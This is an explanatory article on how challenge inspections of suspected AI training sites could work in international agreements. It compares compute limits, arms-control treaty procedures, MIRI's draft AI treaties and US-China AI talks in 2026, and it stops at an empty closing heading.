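# Challenge inspections of suspected AI training sites when no authority can compel access

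## What is a challenge inspection, and why can no one compel it?

A challenge inspection is a visit that one state demands to a site in another state where it suspects a treaty violation. Arms control treaties have included the right to demand such visits for decades, and several proposed agreements on artificial intelligence would copy it. Suppose states A and B have joined an agreement that bans training AI systems above a certain size. State A suspects that a warehouse in state B holds 10,000 AI chips that are being used for a banned training run. State B replies that the building stores furniture. State A wants to send inspectors inside to check. Whether they get in depends partly on the text of the agreement but mostly on whether state B allows it.

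An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training sets those numbers. Computers feed the model text, images or practice problems, measure its errors and adjust the numbers slightly, over and over. A training run is this process from start to finish. For the most capable models, it occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the chips need fast links between them, a large power supply and cooling. An AI data center is a building that provides all this. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the philosopher Wesley Holliday gives the example of the Stargate site in Texas, where OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra. The same chips can also run a finished model for its users, so a building full of them is not in itself evidence of training.

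### Why the limits count computation

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") to make a model. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance, favors rules that focus on compute because it is a physical asset, unlike data and algorithms. Chips can't be copied or sent electronically the way an algorithm can. The infrastructure around them is also hard to hide. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, lists power draw, cooling, networking and a concentrated semiconductor supply chain among the features that help a monitor.

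A limit therefore usually takes the form of a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that no training run may exceed, or that a run may exceed only if its state has declared it and lets others monitor it. For the warehouse the sum is short. One Nvidia H100, a chip that often serves as the yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a real run gets perhaps 40 percent of that. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds. So:

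10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Three months of training in the warehouse would use three times that much. The chips would fill just over 300 racks and draw about 14 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much as ten thousand American homes. That much power would be unusual for a furniture store but not for a factory.

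Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a permitted run next year may produce a model that would have required a banned run this year. Harack and colleagues also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread one run over many distant data centers with little loss. If that happens, the limit will have to cover data centers much smaller than Stargate, and there will be far more suspect sites.

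### What visits to declared sites leave open

An agreement of this kind would probably begin with each state declaring its data centers. Inspectors would then make routine inspections of these sites, on a schedule or at random. If state B declares forty sites and inspectors find them all in order, state A should hardly change its estimate of whether B is cheating. That result is about equally likely whether B is honest or cheating competently, because a competent cheater would put the banned training run in a warehouse it had not declared.

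Routine inspection is still worthwhile. It pushes a cheating government to obtain chips, power and staff outside the declared system, and simple accounting can expose the gap. If state B imported 100,000 chips and inspectors count 90,000, they know that 10,000 are missing but not where they are.

Continuous monitoring also misses any building that state B never declared, because it relies on instruments that inspectors leave at declared sites. These include cameras, seals and meters or, for AI, chips that keep tamper-evident records of their own use. In the scheme that War on the Rocks describes, a jointly governed secretariat would compare such records with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence pointed to a breach. Satellites and intelligence services need no one's permission and can cover all of state B, but Harack and colleagues think they are of limited use here, because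 they show broadly how a state invests in power and chips but don't reliably show what the chips compute.

A challenge inspection fills this gap by letting state A choose the site, including one that state B never declared. A specific suspicion triggers it, whereas routine inspections follow a schedule or random selection. Unlike continuous monitoring, it is a single event.

State B has good reasons to dislike a challenge inspection. State A's suspicion may be mistaken, or a pretext. The warehouse may hold chips that do lawful work for both a company and an intelligence service, and an inspector who came to measure one training run could leave knowing how fast state B can mobilize computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Treaties therefore tend to pair the right to a challenge inspection with managed access, a set of rules that lets the inspected state protect its secrets while still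 answering the inspectors' question.

### Duty, decision and enforcement

People use the phrase "a right to inspect" for three things that normally exist together within a single country. For example, a statute obliges a company to admit tax inspectors. A judge decides that the statute applies to a particular warehouse on a particular day and signs a warrant. If the owner still refuses entry, police officers open the door.

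Creating a legal duty between states to admit inspectors is easier than enforcing it. State B takes on the duty when it ratifies a treaty that contains one, and from then on a refusal breaches international law. The breach matters even if nothing further happens, because other governments can no longer treat the refusal as state B's private business. But the duty comes with conditions, and a government that does not want inspectors will argue that the request fails to meet them. It will say that state A's evidence is thin, that the site lies outside the treaty, or that the inspection is espionage.

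Somebody then has to decide whether the duty applies now. If the treaty leaves the question to the two states, they can exchange letters without ever settling it. A treaty can instead give the decision to a small governing body, usually called an executive council. Either the council must approve each request, or the request goes ahead unless the council stops it. If the request stands, state B has a definite obligation to give access to a specific site on a specific date.

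Enforcement is the power to open that door if state B does not. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 imposes a duty to permit inspections and has a council that can rule on requests, but it has no force to carry out the rulings. Its inspectors are unarmed, and if they find the gate locked, they can only record the refusal and report it. A compelling authority could order access and have the order carried out against the state's will. State B's government has this kind of authority over a warehouse owner, but no higher body has it over state B's government.

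### Consent, and the Security Council's five vetoes

No one can compel a challenge inspection because a treaty generally binds only the states that choose to join it. State B gives its legal consent when it ratifies the treaty, but inspectors also need its cooperation when they land, because it controls the airport, the road and the guards at the gate. It can refuse that cooperation while still legally bound by the treaty. Most arms control treaties also let a member withdraw after some months' notice. Courts do not solve this problem, because the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and if the losing state defies a ruling, the winning state has to turn to the UN Security Council.

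Governments bargain over how many inspections they will consent to. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments that weighed how much doubt a government could accept against how much spying it would have to tolerate. The two sides had other differences as well, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. Since they could not agree on even the number of visits, it is not surprising that no government has signed over the power to send inspectors in by force.

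The fifteen-member Security Council comes nearest to holding such a power. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can determine that a situation threatens international peace, order sanctions and other measures short of force, and authorize military action if those prove inadequate. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so a Chapter VII order to admit inspectors would bind state B even if it had never joined the AI agreement. The Council used this power in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, to require Iraq to accept inspections of its weapons programs.

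Two obstacles could keep the Council from using that power to get inspectors into the warehouse. It has no troops of its own, so it depends on member states willing to act. A decision also needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it at the International Court.

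This arrangement is especially awkward for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both hold vetoes. If state B is one of them, it can veto any Chapter VII action against itself. If state B is a smaller country that hosts chips, the Council could act, provided none of the five permanent members has a stake in the warehouse's contents or a reason to protect state B.

### Where the United States and China stand in December 2026

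No treaty in force gives any state or organization a right to inspect a suspected AI training site. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to report on their own measures. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have so far agreed only to hold talks.

Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with a round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents; Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue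 and incident channel*, pointed out. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking of cooperation with China in general, not of inspections, but the second remark applies to them more directly. It also fits a condition that War on the Rocks attaches to any monitoring deal: a state that expects its lead to bring a lasting, decisive advantage has little reason to let a rival watch. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

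The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had set out modest aims before the trip, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the two countries to swap methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents. The alert mechanism was still not operating in the days before the summit (VOA, 2026). At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

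Bessent added the most specific detail a day later, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. It concerns who gives military orders, not who may train a model or who may check. Trump's own position on regulation is less clear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders want AI regulations, but WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) records that he vowed at the same summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology. The two statements are consistent only if he had national rules in mind.

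Public reports don't make clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Robert Trager, the second author of the Oxford verification study, sees little hope for now that such meetings will produce a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and he proposes a new international body to set AI standards, modeled on the boards that govern global finance. He makes both points in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the Greek version of an essay for Foreign Affairs.

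## How do existing treaties word the right?

The best-known version of the right is in the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers. Under Article IX, any member may request a challenge inspection of "any facility or location", declared or not, on another member's territory or in a place that member controls elsewhere, such as a military base abroad. Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the procedure hour by hour. The annexes are as binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

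To follow the procedure, suppose that state A suspects the warehouse in state B of holding nerve agent instead of AI chips.

### The request and the twelve-hour vote

State A can ask state B for an explanation, which B must give within ten days. Members should try this first where possible, but A can skip it and request an inspection. Before making the request, A may also check that the OPCW has inspectors ready to leave.

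A sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General, who heads the staff, and to the Executive Council at the same time. The request must name state B and the airport or other point of entry where the inspectors will arrive, and give the size and type of the site. It must also cite the provisions that A believes B is breaking, describe the suspected breach and include all appropriate information behind the suspicion. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it is complete, but cannot reject it for weak evidence.

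The request need not include the site's address. A can withhold it until the Director-General needs it to notify B, at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. The Council learns the location at the same time as B. This helps preserve surprise, because B or one of its allies may well sit on the Council. They may find out early that an inspection is coming, and may guess where from the description of the site, but they won't know for certain which building to empty. By comparison, an ordinary chemical plant gets at least 120 hours' notice of a routine inspection.

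The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither A nor B takes part in the decision. Since the Council has 41 members, B needs 31 governments to vote to stop the inspection. Members that abstain, or whose delegates cannot reach their capitals in time, in effect help A. Eleven of them are enough for the inspection to go ahead, or nine if A and B both hold seats. Decisions on other matters of substance need only two-thirds of the members (Ralf Trapp, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2019).

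Under this red-light procedure, the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. The Council continues to review the case afterwards, but its deliberations must not delay the inspection team.

The Director-General then issues an inspection mandate, which turns A's request into working instructions and must conform to that request. The team consists of inspectors whom the OPCW has already designated for challenge inspections, and no member may be a national of A or B. The team tells B the mandate when it arrives.

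### From the airport to the warehouse door

Most deadlines in Part X run from the team's arrival at the point of entry, which is hour 0 in the timeline below. The times are the latest the treaty permits, so a cooperative government could move much faster.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | A files with the Director-General and the Council. The Director-General acknowledges within 1 hour. |
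| Up to 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council can stop the inspection. |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General sends B the request and the location. |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives and informs B of its mandate. |
| Hour 12 | B must have begun recording the vehicles that leave the site. |
| Hour 24 | B must have accepted the perimeter that A requested or proposed another. Talks about it at the point of entry end. |
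| Hour 36 | B must have brought the team to the perimeter. |
| 72 hours after the team gets there | If the two sides still disagree, B's perimeter becomes final. |
| Hour 108 | B must have given access inside the perimeter. |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends unless B agrees to extend it. |
| 72 hours after the team returns to its office | The team submits a preliminary report. |
| 20 days after the inspection | B must have received the draft final report. |
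| 30 days after the inspection | The Director-General must have the final report. |

With the minimum 12 hours' notice, five days can therefore pass between B learning the address and an inspector entering the site. B must open the sites it has declared much sooner. For most of them, it must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of the team's landing, and the briefing and discussion before access may take no more than three hours. An undeclared warehouse can therefore stay shut four times as long as a declared weapons plant, which must open within about 27 hours of the landing.

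Much of that extra time goes to settling the perimeter, the line around the area that the team will inspect. A draws the first version, which must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. B can propose a different line, but it has to enclose all of A's. B therefore cannot use its proposal to exclude a building, and it must give access inside A's line whichever version becomes final. B can gain distance and up to three days of negotiation.

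B could use those days to move the evidence, so Part X provides for exit monitoring. When the inspectors reach the perimeter, they identify the vehicle exits, log traffic and photograph or film departing vehicles. They can also inspect them, although B may limit what they see. The inspectors work from a band up to 50 meters wide around the outside of the perimeter, where they may also point instruments at the site and take samples of air, soil and waste water. These samples can reveal a chemical plant's activities before anyone enters the site.

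The monitoring has two gaps. First, B gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives and does not have to start recording traffic until 12 hours after it arrives, so trucks may go uncounted for a day or more. B may then keep the record itself until the inspectors reach the site. Second, people and their private cars may leave without inspection. That is tolerable when the concern is tons of chemicals, but someone could carry out a trained AI model on a pocket-sized drive.

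### Managed access as a legal rule

Once B opens the site, the two sides negotiate access to each particular place under rules of managed access. In the OPCW text, B must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and seizures or protections for property. B may also protect national security and any secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

Part X gives examples of what B may do. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off data displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products, so that the laboratory does not learn a company's recipes. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

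B may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number or share of the buildings or rooms. Suppose the warehouse has 20 rooms and B lets them pick five. If one room holds nerve agent, the inspectors have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If ten rooms do, the chance of missing all of them is below 2 percent. The method therefore works well only against a large operation.

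If B gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must not invoke security or its constitution to hide a violation.

This last prohibition is hard to apply on the spot, because only B knows what is under the cover. Part X gives no one at the site the authority to settle a dispute over a particular room. The inspectors can argue their case, propose alternatives and put the disagreement in their report. For AI, the list would also need rewriting, since logging off the computers might hide what the inspectors had come to examine.

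The requesting state may ask to send an observer, who can be its own national or a third country's. The inspected state should accept the observer as a rule but can refuse, and the final report then records the refusal. The observer can contact the requesting state's embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the team, but sees only as much of the site as the inspected state allows. The requesting state pays for the observer's stay.

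### The report and the review for abuse

The final report contains the team's factual findings and its assessment of how much access and cooperation B gave. B sees a draft and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept within the OPCW's staff. The Director-General sends the final version to every member. The Council then considers whether B violated the treaty, whether A's request fell within its scope and whether A abused the right. Both states may take part in this review. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether A should bear some of the cost.

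The treaty is vague about who finally decides that a state has broken it. Trapp recalls that some negotiators insisted each government should judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. He infers that the Council can make the finding, because it has the power to decide by majority.

Outright refusal of entry is a clearer case. It breaks Article IX, which obliges each member to permit the inspection. Part X contains no special procedure for a refusal, so the general rules on compliance apply. The Council can ask B to remedy the situation by a deadline. If B does not, the conference of all members can restrict or suspend B's rights under the treaty. Where a prohibited activity may seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference can also recommend collective measures to the members. It must take particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.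 Trapp points out that the collective measures do not include force, which only the Security Council can authorize.

### The test-ban treaty's green light

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that negotiators could not agree to ban in 1963. It requires a vote to approve an inspection rather than to stop one. Article IV, in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), lets any member request an inspection, but at least 30 members of the Executive Council must approve it within 96 hours. The Council is to have 51 members, so abstentions help state B because the inspection is blocked if 22 members do not vote yes.

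A US government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV* describes the long dispute that led to the number 30. One group of states wanted a red-light rule and another wanted a green-light rule, with some of the second group asking for a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The compromise allowed the negotiators to conclude the treaty.

The choice matters most when governments would rather not take sides. Suppose that 20 Council members think A's suspicion is reasonable, ten side with B and the rest want to offend neither. The inspection would go ahead under the chemical treaty but not under the test-ban treaty. The red-light rule leaves B more exposed to a weak or malicious request, which may be why the chemical treaty combines it with a special vote against frivolous requests.

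Part of the test-ban procedure does use a red-light rule. Once the Council has approved an inspection, the team has 60 days and must send a progress report by day 25. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop it. The team needs another majority vote to drill for radioactive samples or to stay for up to 70 more days.

Under the test-ban treaty, A must base its request on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, on technical information from its national technical means, or on both. A defector's account would not be enough by itself, whereas the chemical treaty doesn't limit the kind of information A can use. B also gets more warning under the test-ban treaty. The Director-General sends B the request within six hours and asks for an explanation, which B must give within 72 hours. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request, after at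 least 24 hours' formal notice. Speed still matters because some traces of an explosion fade quickly, but B cannot remove the site of an underground blast as it could a stock of chemicals.

The rules on managed access resemble those in the chemical treaty and include the same reference to constitutional limits. In the US reading, explained in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the commentary, a state would not necessarily violate the treaty if its constitution's protection against unreasonable searches delayed or restricted the inspectors. It would still have to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. The penalties for abuse go further than the chemical treaty's. The Council can make A pay for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to serve on the Council.

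None of this is available yet, because the treaty is not in force. 44 named states must ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that have not.

### Inspections that the IAEA itself requests

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The agency itself requests access, whereas in the inspections above a rival government does. A state that suspects another can tell the agency what it knows, but it cannot order the agency to act.

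The IAEA has used the term "special inspection" since the 1960s. An early set of rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allows one when a report makes it desirable or an unforeseen circumstance requires immediate action. The agency informs its Board of Governors afterwards. The rules cover only the material and plants that a state has placed under safeguards, the agency's system of checks.

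INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model agreement for members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a wider scope. A state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, including material it has failed to declare. The IAEA may make a special inspection to verify a special report from the state, or if it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate for its task. It must first consult the state, and it obtains access to additional places "in agreement with the State". There is no fixed notice period.

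If the state does not agree, the dispute can go to the 35-member Board or to arbitration. Without waiting for the outcome, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, and the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, the Board can report the matter to the Security Council. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can therefore issue something close to an order when a state withholds consent, but inspectors still get access only if the state complies.

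The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 adds a right of "complementary access" in states that accept it. These states declare more than before, including uranium mines and research that involves no nuclear material, and the IAEA can visit to check that a declaration is complete or to resolve a question about it. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building at a nuclear site where its inspectors are already present. At the state's request, the two sides arrange managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons, but the arrangements may not prevent the agency from establishing that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

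The right is narrower at places the state has not listed. The agency can name any location, but only to take environmental samples, such as swabs that pick up microscopic particles of uranium. A state that is "unable" to provide access must try to satisfy the agency at neighboring locations or by other means. A government that wants to keep inspectors out of a building could dispute what "unable" means.

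### A proposal under START I and a quota under Stockholm

START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces, gave each side firm rights to inspect listed facilities. For other places it offered a "visit with special right of access", which required the other party's agreement under the US State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*. A party with an urgent concern could call a special session of the treaty's joint commission and propose such a visit as one way to resolve it. The other party had to reply within seven days, but the reply only had to cover the date and place of the session. It could accept the visit, suggest another method or leave the proposal unanswered. If the parties failed to agree on anything, they had to meet for up to 30 days.

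The Stockholm Document of 1986 took nearly the opposite approach. Thirty-five states, including the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, promised to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance. A state that suspected an unannounced one could demand to inspect the area, and the other state had to agree within 24 hours. It could dispute the reasons for the request, but that could not prevent or delay the inspection. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and survey the area for 48 hours, on the ground, from the air, or both.

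The document did not require a state to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. This quota limited harassment without a council to judge the evidence and filter out bad requests. Inspectors also had no right to enter defense installations, military vehicles or other sensitive points. That was acceptable because they were looking for thousands of soldiers and hundreds of tanks in open country, which they could find without that access. Inspectors looking for AI chips in a warehouse would need a different rule, because they would have to go inside.

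The Stockholm Document had the firmest wording against refusal, but it was only politically binding, not a treaty. A state that refused an inspection would have broken a promise to 34 other states without breaching international law.

### The provisions compared

| Provision | Who triggers it | Who can block it | Notice | Limits on access | Is refusal lawful? | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
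| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | Three-quarters of the Council, within 12 hours | At least 12 hours before arrival | Managed access; 84 hours | No | Report and Council review; possible loss of treaty rights, collective measures, referral to the UN |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Any member, with technical evidence | The Council, unless 30 members approve | At least 24 hours before arrival; B sees the request within 6 hours of filing | Managed access; 60 days, plus up to 70 | No, once the Council approves | Possible loss of treaty rights, collective measures, referral to the UN |
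| IAEA special inspection (INFCIRC/153) | The IAEA | The state can withhold agreement until the Board acts | No fixed period; consultation first | Places and information agreed with the state | Not after the Board calls for urgent action | Board finding; possible report to the Security Council |
| IAEA complementary access (Additional Protocol) | The IAEA | No one, but the state can offer substitutes at some places | 24 hours, or 2 at a site under inspection | Managed access; only sampling at unlisted places | No, apart from permitted substitutes | The remedies of the state's safeguards agreement |
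| START I special access visit | Either side | The other side | By agreement; reply to the request for a session within 7 days | By agreement | Yes | A special session of up to 30 days |
| Stockholm Document | Any participating state | No one, within the yearly quota | Reply within 24 hours; entry within 36 | No entry to sensitive points; 48 hours | No, but the duty is political | Nothing specified |

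A drafter can make refusal unlawful, remove the vote that might block a request and cut the notice to a few hours. Each change makes it harder for state B to refuse without openly breaking its word. But the last column lists only meetings, findings, lost privileges and referrals, and none of these texts authorizes inspectors to force their way in.

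## What do the AI proposals provide?

The most detailed inspection clause for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. MIRI has published two versions of a draft treaty. One accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). In both, Article X provides for challenge inspections and Article III sets up the council that approves them. The inspection provisions are nearly identical except for the vote needed for approval, which determines whether anyone could inspect a site in the United States or China against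 that government's wishes.

No government has taken up either draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the agreement in July, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference, and repeated that the political will for it does not exist.

### What state A would have to show

Under *Article X* of the book draft, an inspection of a suspected site requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". A member can request one, or the council can act on what the treaty's staff have learned from governments and whistleblowers. Neither draft defines "credible", so the council would decide case by case, and it could also ask for more information or drop the matter. State A can therefore only ask for an inspection, whereas under the chemical treaty it would get one unless a large majority objected.

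The phrase "dangerous AI activities" is broad in the November draft, where its scope follows the articles on training, chips and research. One of these articles forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. The warehouse in state B holds 10,000 H100s, 625 times that limit, so state A would need credible information that the chips are there but would not need evidence of what they are computing.

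The November draft also bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^22 need approval and monitoring. The warehouse performs about 4 × 10^18 operations per second at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, so:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^18 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.9 days

State B could therefore finish a banned training run in less time than the chemical treaty gives it to admit inspectors. An AI treaty with a limit this low needs a much faster inspection timetable.

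MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the November draft describes challenge inspections as examinations of "covered facilities". Read literally, that could exclude an undeclared warehouse. The draft itself refers to any "suspected site", the wording a challenge inspection needs.

### Twenty-four hours, twenty inspections

State B must give access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, a large improvement on the chemical treaty, which allows up to 108 hours after the inspectors land. But the 24 hours begin only when the inspection has been called, and neither draft limits how long the council may consider a request before that. The book draft may add a day, because its council must seek consensus for 24 hours before voting on a matter of substance.

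MIRI's drafts also make it harder to surprise state B. The chemical treaty lets state A withhold the address until shortly before the inspectors arrive, but the drafts have no such rule. If state B or one of its allies sits on the council, B may learn which building is under suspicion while the members are still weighing the evidence. In the November draft, where the United States and China are at first the only members, an American request to inspect a Chinese site would go straight to the Chinese government.

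During the 24 hours, officials may watch the site and inspect everyone and every vehicle that leaves it, including the people and private cars that the chemical treaty exempts. Someone could still send a trained model out over a network cable.

The drafts are also vague about who would carry out these checks. In the November draft, the inspectors are "officials from a Party", which could include state B's own police. Foreign officials would be more credible, but they might struggle to reach a remote site within the day. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach declared data centers within 12 hours from an international airport, but a government hiding a data center has no reason to put it somewhere that easy to reach.

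Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one member's territory, far more than either side proposed in the test-ban talks of 1963. However, all requesting states share the 20, and the limit is the same for China as for Luxembourg. Twenty would be too few in a large country if the evidence pointed to a type of building instead of one address. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors guided by power data could visit all aluminum smelters to make sure that none has become a secret data center, and China has many more than 20 smelters. Inspectors would have to treat such visits as routine inspections, or the council would have to raise the limit. The book draft lets a majority raise it, but the November draft requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block an increase in their own limit.

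### Fifteen votes or two

The book draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15. Its *Article III* gives seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and to ten members elected from the world's regions. Each member has one vote, none has a veto, and a majority can approve an inspection. No rule keeps the requesting state or the inspected state from voting.

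Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the 15 members. The United States or China could vote against an inspection of a site on its own territory, but to block it, either would need seven other members to vote no, abstain or stay away. A smaller state without a seat would need eight.

Another sentence in Article III provides for decisions by a majority of members "present and voting", which would make abstentions irrelevant. If five members vote for an inspection, four vote against and six abstain, the inspection fails under the eight-vote rule but passes under this one. The drafters would have to choose between the two rules. They might also reconsider the two-thirds quorum, because six members could block any vote by being absent, although it takes eight to defeat an inspection when all members attend.

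The November draft is simpler. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can approve an inspection only by consensus. Each can therefore block an inspection of its own territory or of a third country, such as an ally that hosts its companies' chips. A smaller state has no vote, so it cannot stop an inspection that both powers want. If it suspects one of them, an inspection requires that power's consent. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may grow, but under a consensus rule every new member would add another veto.

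Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose that it declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and accept both routine and challenge inspections. As long as the consensus rule applied, China would have to approve every challenge inspection in Taiwan.

| Site in | Book draft: who can block approval | November draft: who can block approval | Chemical treaty: who can stop the inspection |
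|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | Eight of 15 members by not voting yes, or six by staying away | The United States or China | 31 of 41 members, not counting the two states in dispute |
| China | The same | The United States or China | The same |
| A smaller state | The same | The United States or China; the state itself has no vote | The same |

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the chemical treaty, but both MIRI drafts replace its red-light procedure with a green-light one, so an inspection fails if the council does nothing. With a red-light rule and the same three-quarters threshold, 12 of the book draft's 15 council members would have to vote to stop an inspection, so State A would need far fewer supporters on the council.

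If a red-light rule also excluded the two states in dispute from voting, as the chemical treaty does, no one on the two-member council could vote to block an American request to inspect a Chinese site, and every such request would succeed. The yearly limit in MIRI's drafts could contain abuse, much like the quota in the Stockholm Document. The two powers could allow each other a few inspections a year without approval and require a vote for any more.

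Scher and colleagues want a consensus rule so that the council reflects who actually leads in AI and each state gives up as little autonomy as possible to verification. In return, the United States and China each run their own verification effort with their own intelligence services, and each receives everything that the treaty's technical staff collect. If the United States blocked an inspection, China would still have its satellites, its agents and the staff's data. But those might be the same sources that raised the suspicion and could not settle it, which is why China would have wanted an inspection. The book draft contains a stronger right to inspect, but it is easier to imagine Washington and Beijing signing the November draft.

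### Approval of inspectors as a second veto

A state that loses the vote in the book draft can still stop an inspection by refusing to approve the inspectors. Both versions of Article X require the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the team's members. The treaty's staff are supposed to work with member states to maintain lists of approved inspectors.

How much this matters depends on when state B gives its approval. If B approves a long list of people when it joins, and the staff can later send anyone on that list, B has reasonable protection against spies. If B can approve or reject each team after a request arrives, it can reject everyone. Neither draft makes clear which arrangement applies. Neither sets a minimum number of names or a deadline for approval, or provides a substitute team if the two states cannot agree.

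The gap creates a conflict within Article X. State A would argue that State B must open the warehouse within 24 hours, even if it objects to the inspectors. State B would reply that it owes access only to a team it has approved. B could also stall without refusing outright, by asking for more information about one inspector's past employer and objecting to another's nationality. This could take days, during which a banned training run at the warehouse could finish.

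In the book draft, this would let the United States stop an inspection after losing a council vote 14 to one. Under the November draft, it may be the only veto available to a smaller state. It would matter least to the United States and China, which can each already block an inspection in the council.

Another difficulty is that the council may propose an inspection based on its staff's own analysis, without a request from any member. The drafts do not settle who would then approve the team on the requesting side.

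The chemical treaty avoids most of these problems. A member can reject inspectors on the organization's list in advance, but it cannot remove a designated inspector from the team once it has notice of an inspection. A similar sentence in Article X would keep the protection against spies and remove most of the second veto.

### How far other proposals go

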